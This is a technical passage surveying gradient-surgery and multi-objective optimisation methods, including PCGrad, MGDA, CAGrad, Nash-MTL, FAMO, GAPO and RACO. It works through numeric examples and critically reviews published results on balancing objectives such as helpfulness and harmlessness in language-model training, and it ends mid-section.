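Gradient surgery changes how the objectives' gradients combine into the update $d$, whereas constraints and products change how an answer's scores combine into one number. The methods differ in how they handle the conflicting pair from earlier, $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-2,1)$, whose plain sum makes loss 1 worse. Below, an objective's gain is $g_i\cdot d$, the first-order decrease in its loss per unit of step size.

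### Removing the conflicting part

PCGrad, by Yu and colleagues, removes from each gradient the component that points against another. If $g_i\cdot g_j<0$, it replaces $g_i$ with

$$g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j,$$

and otherwise leaves $g_i$ alone. It then adds up the results. In the example, $g_1$ becomes $(1,0)+0.4\,(-2,1)=(0.2,0.4)$ and $g_2$ becomes $(-2,1)+2\,(1,0)=(0,1)$. The update is $(0.2,1.4)$, with gains of 0.2 and 1.0, so both losses fall.

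When two gradients conflict at an angle $\phi$, objective $i$ gains $\|g_i\|^2\sin^2\phi$. Neither objective gets worse, but progress slows sharply as the gradients approach opposite directions. At 170°, each objective gains only 3% of what a step along its own gradient would give.

With three or more objectives, PCGrad makes the projections one at a time in random order. Suppose it makes $g_1$ perpendicular to $g_2$ and then projects the result against $g_3$. The second projection adds a positive multiple of $g_3$, so if $g_2$ and $g_3$ conflict, the result conflicts with $g_2$ again. The final sum can therefore still harm an objective. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) avoids this with UPGrad, which projects each gradient onto the set of directions that harm no objective and then averages the projections. For the two example vectors, UPGrad gives $(0.1,0.7)$, half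 of PCGrad's update.

### The shortest combination

Jean-Antoine Désidéri's multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients, a set known as their convex hull:

$$d=\sum_i\alpha_i g_i,\qquad \alpha=\arg\min_{\alpha_i\ge0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1}\Big\|\sum_i\alpha_i g_i\Big\|.$$

For two conflicting gradients, the weight on the first is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{\|g_2\|^2-g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}=\frac{5+2}{10}=0.7.$$

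The update is $d = 0.7\,g_1+0.3\,g_2=(0.1,0.3)$, and both objectives gain 0.1. The gains are equal because $d$ is the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which makes it perpendicular to the difference between any two gradients with positive weight. Among updates of the same length, $d$ makes the smallest gain as large as possible.

Duplicating an objective doesn't affect MGDA, because the convex hull of the gradients stays the same. If four helpfulness measures all had the gradient $g_2$ and harmlessness had $g_1$, the plain sum would be $(-7,4)$, but MGDA would still give $(0.1,0.3)$.

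However, equal gains can be a poor goal. The shortest vector is never longer than the shortest gradient, so an almost finished objective, whose gradient is close to zero, slows progress on all the others.

### Staying close to the average

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, proposed CAGrad, which looks for the largest smallest gain within a ball around the average gradient $g_0$:

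$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i\cdot d\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

In the example, $g_0=(-0.5,0.5)$ has length 0.71, so $c=0.8$ gives a ball of radius 0.57 around $g_0$. At the centre, loss 1 has the smaller gain, −0.5, and moving along $g_1$ raises it fastest. Moving the full radius in that direction gives $d=(0.066,0.5)$, with gains of 0.07 for loss 1 and 0.37 for loss 2. This is the solution because loss 1 still has the smaller gain, and no other point in the ball gives loss 1 a larger gain.

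In general, CAGrad's update is

$$d=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|},\qquad g_w=\sum_i w_ig_i,$$

where the weights $w$ are non-negative, sum to one and minimize $g_w\cdot g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_w\|$. The search therefore has one variable per objective instead of one per parameter.

At $c=0$ the update is the average gradient, and for very large $c$ its direction approaches MGDA's. If $c$ is below 1, the average loss is guaranteed to fall to first order, but individual losses may rise. In the example, loss 1 rises if $c$ is below about 0.71. At $c=0.4$, it rises by $0.22s$.

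### What GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO equalize

GradNorm, introduced by Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, adjusts the weights on the losses until the weighted gradients have similar lengths. As *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) explains, it also tries to make the tasks learn at the same pace. The target length for objective $i$ is

$$\|w_i g_i\|\approx\bar G\,r_i^{\alpha},$$

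where $\bar G$ is the average weighted length and $r_i$ compares the share of its initial loss that the objective still has with the average share. A positive $\alpha$ gives slower objectives longer gradients. With $\alpha=0$ and weights that sum to two, the example weights settle at 1.38 and 0.62, and the update is $(0.15,0.62)$. Two gradients of equal length can't harm each other's objectives when added, unless they are exactly opposite. GradNorm ignores angles, though, so with more objectives several similar gradients can still outweigh one that opposes them.

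Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat the objectives as parties negotiating over the update. Their algorithm, Nash-MTL, uses the Nash bargaining solution from game theory, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The update is $d=\sum_i\alpha_ig_i$ with positive weights that satisfy

$$g_i\cdot d=\frac{1}{\alpha_i}\quad\text{for every } i,$$

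so every objective has the same weight times gain. For the example vectors, this gives $(0.32,1.38)$, with gains of 0.32 and 0.73. Doubling the scale of one loss halves its weight and leaves the update unchanged.

*Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) adds preference weights $p_i$ as exponents in the product, which changes the condition to $g_i\cdot d=p_i/\alpha_i$. If the developer sets the preferences to 0.8 and 0.2, the gains become 0.36 and 0.21, so both losses still fall.

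FAMO (fast adaptive multitask optimization; Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) aims to reduce all losses at the same relative rate, so a loss of 2 should fall twice as fast as a loss of 1. This amounts to applying MGDA to the gradients of the log-losses, $g_i/L_i$. If the example losses are 1 and 2, the shortest combination of these gradients has weights of 0.53 and 0.47. After FAMO's rescaling, the update is $(0.08,0.31)$, and the gains are 0.08 and 0.15.

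FAMO takes one step on the weighted loss, measures how far each log-loss fell, and then shifts weight away from the objectives that improved most. It doesn't need the separate gradients or have to solve this problem again at every step.

| Method | Update | Gain on loss 1 | Gain on loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| MGDA | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
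| CAGrad, $c=0.8$ | (0.07, 0.5) | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| GradNorm, $\alpha=0$ | (0.15, 0.62) | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.32, 1.38) | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| FAMO, losses of 1 and 2 | (0.08, 0.31) | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The length of an update depends partly on whether the method adds or averages the gradients, which a developer can offset with the learning rate. The important comparison is the ratio between the gains on the two objectives, which is the same for GradNorm and Nash-MTL because both updates point halfway between the two gradients.

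### Where training stops

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, a helpfulness loss of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and a harmlessness loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. Every value from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, because no change to $\theta$ in that range improves both losses. Below 0, both gradients point the same way, so if training starts at −1, MGDA raises $\theta$ to 0, the best value for helpfulness, and stops. If training starts at 2, MGDA stops at 1, the best value for harmlessness. PCGrad with small steps behaves in almost the same way, because the gradients are opposite between 0 and 1 and both methods return zero there.

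MGDA guarantees that each update either improves every objective to first order or is zero at a Pareto critical point, but it doesn't control which critical point training reaches. For PCGrad with two convex losses and a small enough step, Yu and colleagues prove convergence either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. They argue that batch noise makes exact opposition unlikely in practice. But noise is a poor way to choose between helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer who wants a particular trade-off has to specify it some other way.

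CAGrad with $c<1$ is proven to converge to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero. In the one-parameter example, it continues to $\theta=0.5$, the minimum of the average loss, although between 0 and 1 it moves at only $1-c$ times the speed of ordinary gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent stops at the same kind of point, so CAGrad may take a different path and find a better minimum, but it optimizes for the same trade-off.

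Nash-MTL has no solution when two gradients are exactly opposite, because no update improves both objectives. FAMO includes a small decay term that pulls its weights on the objectives back towards equality. In the limit of small steps, training can settle only where the gradient of the summed log-losses is zero, which includes any minimum of the product of the losses. Minimising that product is risky for DPO pairs with reversed labels, because it is largest when the two losses are equal and approaches zero as either loss does. The decay therefore slowly pushes the model away from a compromise and towards one of the answers.

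A critical point can also be a bad solution for every objective. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) gives an example with two losses that are both zero at the same point. The second loss is zero everywhere on a circle through that point. When MGDA reaches the circle, the second loss's gradient becomes zero, so the shortest combination puts all the weight on that gradient and the update is zero. Training stalls there with the first loss still high, although moving along the circle would lower it without raising the second.

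### GAPO: normalizing before MGDA

Gradient-adaptive policy optimization (GAPO), by Li and colleagues, applies MGDA to reinforcement learning with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. To stop the shorter gradient from dominating, it first divides each gradient by a power of its length:

$$\tilde g_i=\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^{p}},\qquad p=1\text{ or }2.$$

It then takes the shortest weighted average of the $\tilde g_i$. Each objective with a positive weight improves in proportion to $\|g_i\|^p$, so those with longer gradients improve more. In the example, $p=1$ gives $(0.05,0.22)$ and $p=2$ gives $(0.02,0.14)$.

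For two conflicting gradients, setting the power $p$ to 0 gives MGDA, $p=1$ gives the direction of Nash-MTL, and $p=2$ gives the direction of PCGrad. Li and colleagues interpret a long gradient as a sign that an objective still needs improvement, but length also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying a reward by a constant leaves the direction unchanged only when $p=1$.

The description of GAPO's training is ambiguous because one equation applies the weights to the original losses instead of the normalized gradients. With two objectives and $p=1$, the weights are always one half each, so following that equation literally would be ordinary training on the average loss. The equation may just contain a notation error.

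A version called P-GAPO replaces the MGDA step with a sum of the normalized gradients, using weights $\lambda_i$ chosen by the user. The update is then no longer guaranteed to improve every objective. In the example, both losses fall only if each weight is above 47%. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give $(0.62,0.09)$, which raises loss 2 by $1.15s$.

### MGDA-Decoupled: dividing by the loss

MGDA-Decoupled divides each DPO gradient by its current loss, finds the weights of the shortest combination, and then applies those weights to the original gradients:

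$$c=\arg\min_{c_i\ge0,\ \sum_i c_i=1}\Big\|\sum_i c_i\frac{g_i}{L_i}\Big\|,\qquad d=\sum_i c_i g_i.$$

The ratio $L_i/\|g_i\|$ roughly estimates how far the parameters are from the objective's optimum, provided its lowest possible loss is near zero. An objective with a high loss and a small gradient is probably far from converging, so it gets more weight. Conflicting labels violate this assumption, because two DPO objectives that disagree about the same pairs can't both reach a loss near zero. A high loss may then reflect the conflict rather than slow convergence.

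The weights come from the same minimization as FAMO's, but this method applies them to the original gradients, so the update may not reduce every loss. With losses of 1 and 2, the example weights are again 0.53 and 0.47, and the update is $(-0.41,0.47)$, which makes loss 1 worse. The method is certain to find a shared descent direction only when the losses are equal and it reduces to MGDA, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe it as finding one. The losses are equal at the first step of DPO, when each is $\ln2$.

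Unequal losses also change where training stops. If two gradients are exactly opposite, MGDA returns a zero update, but MGDA-Decoupled keeps lowering the larger loss and raising the smaller one until the two are equal. It therefore favors equal losses, which may not be what the developer wants.

### RACO: limiting the correction

Chen and colleagues adapt CAGrad to DPO losses with user weights $w_i$ that sum to one. They found that CAGrad could shift an update too far towards an objective with a small weight, so their method, RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives), limits the correction. Each step of training works as follows:

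1. Compute each objective's DPO loss and gradient $g_i$ on a batch, and the weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_iw_ig_i$.
2. Find the non-negative weights $p$, summing to one, that minimize $G_p\cdot g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p=\sum_ip_ig_i$.
3. Reduce any $p_i$ that exceeds the user's weight: $\tilde p_i=\min(p_i,w_i)$.
4. Form $\tilde G=\sum_i\tilde p_ig_i$ and update the parameters with
$$d=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|},$$
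or with $g_0$ alone if $\tilde G$ is zero.

For two objectives, the second step has a closed-form solution that needs only the inner products between the gradients. Chen and colleagues set $c$ to 0.4 for instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, and 0.8 for Qwen and Gemma base models.

With user weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and $c=0.8$, the weighted gradient of the example vectors is $(0.4,0.2)$, with gains of 0.4 and −0.6. CAGrad's correction weights are about 0.51 and 0.49, which give an update of $(0.15,0.46)$ and gains of 0.15 on both losses. RACO cuts the second correction weight to 0.2, which gives an update of $(0.57,0.51)$ and gains of 0.57 and −0.63. Loss 2 therefore rises slightly more than under the plain weighted sum.

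RACO's limit therefore gives up common improvement to stay closer to the user's weights. Chen and colleagues' illustration shows the same effect. The first objective has a weight of 0.05, and over 100 steps its loss rises from 1.41 to 1.77 with CAGrad, 2.19 with RACO and 2.87 with a plain weighted sum.

Chen and colleagues prove that for $c<1$ and a small enough learning rate, training can converge only to points that are both Pareto critical and critical points of the weighted loss. As with CAGrad, ordinary training on a weighted sum can stop at the same points. They also prove that clipping gives a stronger guarantee of progress on the weighted loss at each step. But their measure of progress is highest when the correction points along $g_0$, which is the same as taking a longer ordinary step. The theorem explains why clipping speeds up training on the weighted loss, but not why it would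 resolve a conflict better.

### CoCoA: partial projection

*CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to prefer, for example, Korean drinks when a sentence mentions Korea and to stay neutral when it gives no cultural cue. It uses a softer version of PCGrad that removes only a fraction of the conflicting component from each gradient. For objective $i$ against objective $j$, that fraction is $d_j/(d_i+d_j)$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the objectives' distances from their target scores, so the objective further from its target keeps more of its gradient.

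If both objectives are equally far from their targets, the method removes half of each conflicting component. For the example vectors, this gives $(-0.4,1.2)$, and loss 1 rises by $0.4s$, compared with $s$ under the plain sum. However, partial projection no longer guarantees that neither objective gets worse.

### Computation and memory

Ordinary joint training adds up the losses and computes one gradient. Most forms of gradient surgery require a separate backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) for each objective and store the resulting gradients. At two bytes per parameter, each gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so storing gradients for four objectives takes 56 gigabytes.

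The amount of extra computation depends on whether the objectives share examples. If each objective has its own examples, separate passes over the smaller sets take about as much work as one pass over all of them. If several rewards score the same answers, as they often do in GRPO, each additional objective needs another backward pass over the same text. Finding the weights adds little computation, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues report that the amount was negligible with four objectives.

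Several methods save memory or time. CoCoA trains only LoRA adapters, so its gradients have fewer entries. CAGrad can compute separate gradients for a random subset of the objectives and treat the rest as one group. GradNorm can measure gradient lengths on a single shared layer. GAPO uses the last layer's gradients in place of the full ones, although a direction that improves every objective in the last layer may not do so in the rest of the network. FAMO runs one backward pass on the weighted loss, then measures each loss a second time.

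### Noisy batches

Noisy batches bias gradient surgery but not a plain average of gradients. Suppose one parameter has a true gradient of 1 for both objectives, and noise independently makes each estimate either 4 or −2 with equal probability. The two estimates have opposite signs in half the batches, even though the true gradients agree, and MGDA then returns zero. It returns 4 in a quarter of batches and −2 in the remaining quarter, so its average update is 0.5 instead of 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence proof doesn't cover training on batches.

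Noise also makes estimated gradients longer, and MGDA gives less weight to longer gradients. If two objectives have perpendicular true gradients of the same length, each should get a weight of one half. But if one objective has so few examples in the batch that its estimated gradient has ten times the squared length of the other's, MGDA gives it a weight of only 1/11. A small harmlessness dataset could lose most of its influence this way.

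Noise pulls the cosines between gradients towards zero, which leaves PCGrad little to remove. The most negative average cosine that Bhandari and colleagues measured was −0.007. At that value, PCGrad would remove a component only 0.7% as long as the gradient, and the update would be almost identical to a plain sum. MGDA and GAPO would still change the update, but mainly by reweighting gradients of different lengths.

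### Adam's rescaling

Yu and colleagues pass PCGrad's result to an ordinary optimizer such as Adam, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues also train with Adam. Adam scales each parameter's update by a different factor. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of these factors, then, ignoring momentum, the parameters move by $-s\,P\,d$. The gain for objective $i$ becomes $g_i\cdot Pd$, which can be negative even when $g_i\cdot d$ is positive.

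The effect can be large on Adam's first step. Adam has no history to average yet, so it moves every parameter by the same amount and keeps only the sign of each component of the update. The updates from PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad at $c=0.8$ all have two positive components, so Adam turns each of them into $(1,1)$. The gain is then 1 for loss 1 and −1 for loss 2. Surgery prevents the harm that the plain sum would do to loss 1, but loss 2 now gets worse.

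Adam's later steps depend on past gradients and may change the update's direction less. Adam also cancels any constant factor in the length of the updates, so MGDA's short steps don't stay short. To make the guarantee hold for the step Adam actually takes, a developer would have to include $P$ in the inner products when choosing the update.

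## Whether gradient surgery beats a tuned weighted sum

Gradient surgery usually takes more computation per step than a weighted sum, so it is only worth using if it produces a better model for the same total computation. A fair comparison should test the weighted sum with more than one set of weights, because surgery can beat equal weights and still do no better than weights of 0.3 and 0.7. It should also give both methods equal computation, repeat the runs with different random seeds, and use a judge that isn't biased toward one of the objectives.

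### Early gains and stronger baselines

Yu and colleagues introduced PCGrad in 2020 and reported that it beat a plain sum of the losses on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. On CelebA, where a network predicts 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces, they reported an average error of 8.69% for PCGrad and 8.95% for MGDA.

In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) retested PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods against a plain sum, without searching for better weights. They gave the plain sum the usual protections against overfitting: a penalty on large parameters, dropout (switching off random units during training), and stopping at the best validation accuracy. On CelebA, they tuned the penalty for every method.

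No method clearly beat the plain sum on CelebA, on pairs of overlaid digits or on street scenes. One method drew new random weights at every step and did about as well as the methods that compute a gradient for each task. The confidence intervals came from ten runs on the digits and three on CelebA.

For the robot tasks, Kurin and colleagues stabilized training with a larger store of past experience, a penalty on the policy's parameters and better reward normalization. The plain sum then matched PCGrad on a set of 10 tasks. On a set of 50, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but within the noise. They believe Yu and colleagues' plain sum did worse because its rewards were not normalized.

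The extra training time varied a lot. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on CelebA's 40 tasks, but only 30% longer on the street scenes. On the 50 robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that gradient surgery often helps by limiting overfitting. Without dropout or the parameter penalty, the plain sum overfitted CelebA early. The special methods overfitted later, much as the plain sum did with a penalty. MGDA can also stop before it reaches a minimum of the summed loss, which fits the finding that the summed gradient late in training was larger under MGDA than under the plain sum. If this explanation is right, surgery may add little to language-model training that already uses a drift penalty and makes only one or two passes over the data.

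### Searching the weights

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared gradient surgery with the trade-off front produced by varying the weights in a weighted sum. They trained one network to translate English into two languages, and set the weights by sampling the two datasets in nine proportions. They tried six learning rates for each proportion, so each front took 54 models. They ran PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and two other methods with the same learning rates, batch size and number of steps. They kept the network small, at 120 million parameters, so that the languages would compete for capacity.

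With French and Chinese, every special method ended on the same front as the weighted sums. In most runs, the weights these methods implied barely changed, so the methods were in effect training on a fixed weighted sum. French and German gave similar results.

Romanian had 0.6 million training examples, compared with 41 million for French. Weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best held-out results on both languages at once. The special methods stayed close to equal weights and did significantly worse.

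Computing separate gradients cut training speed from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. Xin and colleagues found that the extra time was better spent on a larger network. A network with four times as many layers, trained on a weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved the whole Pareto front.

Training 54 models also takes a long time. If the developer already knows a good learning rate, trying nine weights takes as long as about four runs with separate gradients. Surgery could therefore save time if it reliably found the trade-off the developer wants, but the methods ended at different points on the front. MGDA was the best when French counted for 90% of the evaluation, while PCGrad and GradNorm were better when the languages counted equally.

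In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) made the search for loss weights more efficient. They trained 12 models in parallel with different loss weights. On DomainNet, which has images in six styles such as photographs, paintings and sketches, they replaced the worst quarter of the models with copies of the best quarter every five epochs and randomly changed the copies' loss weights. They then trained a new model with the loss weights they had found. The table gives average accuracy over two seeds, with the best of three learning rates for each method.

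| Method | DomainNet, six styles | CelebA, eight groups of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 46.78% | 91.23% |
| Searched weights | 48.01% | 91.28% |
| CAGrad | 42.82% | 91.27% |
| PCGrad | 42.78% | 91.18% |

On DomainNet, equal weights, which require no search, beat both forms of surgery by about four points. Royer and colleagues note that surgery was not designed for learning one task across several kinds of image. On CelebA, all the methods were within 0.1 points of one another, and the figure for searched weights is the better result from two search procedures.

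The search also maximized average accuracy, the same measure that the table reports. The average rose, but accuracy fell from 46.6% to 45.0% on DomainNet's sketches and from 20.5% to 19.5% on its infographics. A developer who needs every objective to improve would have to search for that instead of the highest average.

The ranking of weights changed little with model size, so a developer can search for good weights on a smaller model first. Counting gradient conflicts was less useful. On CelebA, conflicts became more common late in training without harming the final model. Model size strongly affected how well joint training worked but had little effect on how often gradients conflicted.

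### Why the published results disagree

Published results on CelebA vary more between papers for the same method than they do between methods. Xin and colleagues collected average error rates from five other papers and added their own.

| Method | Range in other papers | Xin and colleagues, validation set | Xin and colleagues, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted or plain sum | 8.71% to 9.99% | 8.73% | 9.23% |
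| MGDA | 8.25% to 10.82% | 9.24% | 9.53% |
| PCGrad | 8.69% to 10.01% | 8.89% | 9.35% |

Many of the published figures are close to their validation results. Researchers use the validation set to decide when to stop training, so reporting results on that set makes a model look better than it is. For the plain or weighted sum, doing so lowered the reported error by half a point, more than the 0.12-point gap between it and PCGrad on the test set.

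The choice of learning rates can also hide or create a gain. Xin and colleagues simulated searches over three learning rates, each ten times the last, and varied the starting value. The best result varied six to seven times as much across these searches as across random seeds at one good learning rate. Running several seeds at a poorly chosen learning rate is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

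The two critical studies also disagree about equal weights. On street scenes, the loss for labelling objects was about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave labelling a weight below 0.2. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive, but they chose the best checkpoint separately for each measure, so the results for labelling and depth could come from different points in training. This hides some of the conflict between the tasks that would appear in a single final model.

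### Trade-offs that no weighted sum reaches

If all the losses are convex, a weighted sum can reach any point on the Pareto front given the right weights, so no other method can beat it. Neural network losses aren't convex, and Hu, Xian and colleagues give conditions under which weighted sums can't reach part of the front, even in narrow linear networks.

All $k$ tasks in these networks use the same inputs and a squared-error loss. A shared layer of width $k$ or more removes the trade-off, so the analysis covers widths of 1 and $k-1$.

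At width 1, the network has a single shared feature, represented by a unit vector $s$. Let $\hat y_i$ be the best linear prediction for task $i$. If $\hat y_i$ also has length one, the feature captures a share $(\hat y_i\cdot s)^2$ of it. The sign of $\hat y_i\cdot s$ doesn't matter, because the task's own output can reverse it. Weighted sums reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some $\hat y_i$ can make all their pairwise inner products nonnegative.

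Hu and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient and, under technical assumptions about the front's shape, also necessary. With three tasks, those assumptions aren't needed. At width $k-1$, a similar condition applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products. For randomly drawn predictions, the probability of meeting the width-1 condition is $2^{-O(k^2)}$, which falls very quickly as tasks are added.

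Two tasks always meet the condition, since flipping one sign is enough. In these networks, a weighted sum can therefore reach every trade-off between two objectives, but it may miss some when there are three or more.

Suppose the best predictions for three tasks are vectors of length one, and every pair has an inner product of −0.2. Flipping the signs of any of the vectors still leaves at least one negative pair. One Pareto optimal feature captures 36% of each task, so its weighted average is 36% for any weights that sum to one. But some other feature always has a weighted average of at least 40%, so no weighted sum selects the balanced feature. With equal weights, the best features include one that captures 60%, 60% and 0% of the tasks and another that captures 80%, 20% and 20%.

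Hu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used a network of width 1 to predict three torques of a robot arm. They tried 100,000 random sets of task weights, and the solutions clustered around ones that did well on only one or two tasks. Two versions of MGDA, run on the full dataset until they converged, found balanced solutions. The pattern held for several random starting points.

This is an advantage for MGDA, which can stop at any Pareto critical point. It gives less reason to use CAGrad with $c<1$ or RACO, since both keep reducing the weighted loss. In the three-task example with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the balanced feature is a saddle point of the weighted loss, so training would normally leave it.

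The theorem covers linear networks of two particular widths, so it doesn't contradict the translation results. Hu and colleagues call for a new theory to explain why weighted sums do so well in modern networks. The theorem is still a reason to test gradient surgery on language models when a model must do reasonably well on all of three or more objectives.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness with PPO

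Xin and colleagues studied only supervised learning and left reinforcement learning an open question. The robot experiments used reinforcement learning, but not language models or learned reward models. Li and colleagues tested GAPO on Mistral-7B, using PPO and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The table shows scores on held-out PKU-SafeRLHF prompts.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
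|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| PPO on helpfulness alone | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| PPO on harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| PPO with adaptive reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts. GAPO beat adaptive reward weights on both objectives, while MGDA without normalization was slightly better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness. On HH-RLHF prompts, GAPO with $p=1$ again beat adaptive weights. It gave harmless answers 89.5% of the time, compared with 86.8% for adaptive weights, and scored 12.56 on helpfulness, compared with 12.37.

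Most of GAPO's advantage over MGDA must come from dividing each gradient by its length. With two objectives and $p=1$, GAPO's update points in the same direction as a weighted sum with weights proportional to $1/\|g_i\|$. A developer might get much of the benefit by finding good fixed weights, but this table doesn't include any fixed weighted sums for comparison.

Li and colleagues compared a fixed weighted sum of rewards with P-GAPO, the version that lets the user choose weights. They trained both with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO was mostly better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The same weight has different effects in the two methods, because P-GAPO applies its weights after normalizing the gradients. The weighted sum might therefore match P-GAPO's results at 0.4 and 0.6 if it used a weight they did not try, such as 0.5.

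Li and colleagues scored these answers with the same reward models they used in training, so the scores could include gains from exploiting those models' errors. They also had GPT-4o compare each model with the starting model, on 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial prompts for harmlessness. Using separate prompts and instructions for the two qualities stopped the judge from trading one against the other. GAPO with $p=1$ did better than Safe RLHF and was competitive with the single-objective models on their own objectives. But the tables give one score per method with no variation between seeds, so it's hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are.

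### Better summaries and shorter summaries

Chen and colleagues tested RACO by training Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred summary was the one people had chosen for the quality objective, and the shorter one for the conciseness objective. These were different summaries in 60% of pairs, so the two DPO losses had opposite labels for those pairs.

One paper compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, a method that adapts the weights on several preference losses. It tested each method at five quality weights from 0.2 to 0.8, and RACO had the best Pareto front between quality and conciseness for both models. At a quality weight of 0.8, all three methods improved quality on Llama, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

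The measure behind this front limits what it can show. For each held-out pair, the score is $\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))$, where $y_w$ is the summary that the objective prefers. On a reversed pair, the quality and conciseness scores always add up to one, whatever the model does. On a pair where the objectives agree, the two scores are equal. If 60% of the held-out pairs are reversed and $a$ is the average score on the rest, then

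$$\text{quality}+\text{conciseness}=0.6+0.8a.$$

A better front on this measure therefore means a higher $a$. RACO did better on the pairs where the objectives agreed, and no method could have improved both scores on the other pairs. Longer training steps could also raise $a$. At $c=0.4$, RACO's correction can make an update up to 40% longer than the weighted gradient, although an optimizer such as Adam would largely cancel a constant difference in length. So the result depends on how well the baselines' learning rates were chosen.

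A second test avoids this problem because it scores new summaries. Chen and colleagues trained the models for summary quality and for faithfulness to the original post, and two judge models scored the trained models' summaries of 2,000 posts. RACO again had the better Pareto front, especially at weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

### A judge that puts harmlessness first

Chen and colleagues trained four Qwen and Gemma models on BeaverTails to be helpful and harmless. Separate judge models scored the two objectives, and RACO had a better trade-off than the baselines across the models. When GPT-5.1 compared whole answers, with instructions to prioritize harmlessness, RACO's win rates against the two baselines ranged from 43.4% to 78.9%.

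With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53.0% to 76.5%. With equal weights, three of the eight win rates were slightly below 50%. The published percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which ties counted as half a win. If that was the test size, each rate has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so at least eight of the rates are clearly above 50%, and the 43.4% win rate is not clearly below it.

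These rates are hard to use as a test of RACO because the judge was instructed to put harmlessness first. If a developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8, such a judge will reward a method for being more cautious than the developer asked. In one example at this weight, a user asked for slang terms about adult films. The model trained on the weighted DPO loss listed some terms with many warnings, while the RACO model declined to list them and described how film critics discuss the subject.

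The same instructions can also lower RACO's win rate. At high harmlessness weights, its answers were slightly less harmless than the baselines' but much more helpful, and the judge gave little credit for the extra helpfulness. Separate scores for each objective are therefore more informative here than a single win rate.

RACO also has a setting to tune, $c$, that a weighted sum doesn't have. Chen and colleagues searched for a suitable value for each model family. Clipping the correction helped mainly when the weights were very unequal.

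MGDA-Decoupled, the other recent method for DPO losses, favours equal losses. Comparing it only with an equally weighted sum would be misleading, because equal weights don't necessarily produce equal losses. A fair baseline would be a weighted sum with weights tuned to make the losses equal.

### Maths, chat and instructions in one model

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) report larger gains from surgery. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with a version of GRPO on maths, general chat and instruction following. They used rules to check maths answers and instruction following, and a reward model to score chat responses. Each subject had roughly 8,000 prompts, and every method made two passes over each subject's data, except in some longer runs.

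Qwen was first trained on maths and chat in separate stages. When chat came second, the final chat score was 9.6 points below that of a model trained only on chat. When maths came second, the final maths score was 1.3 points below a maths-only model's. Maths training also sharply reduced the chat ability learned earlier, while chat training reduced maths ability less. Adding instruction following as a third stage, after chat and maths, lowered both scores further.

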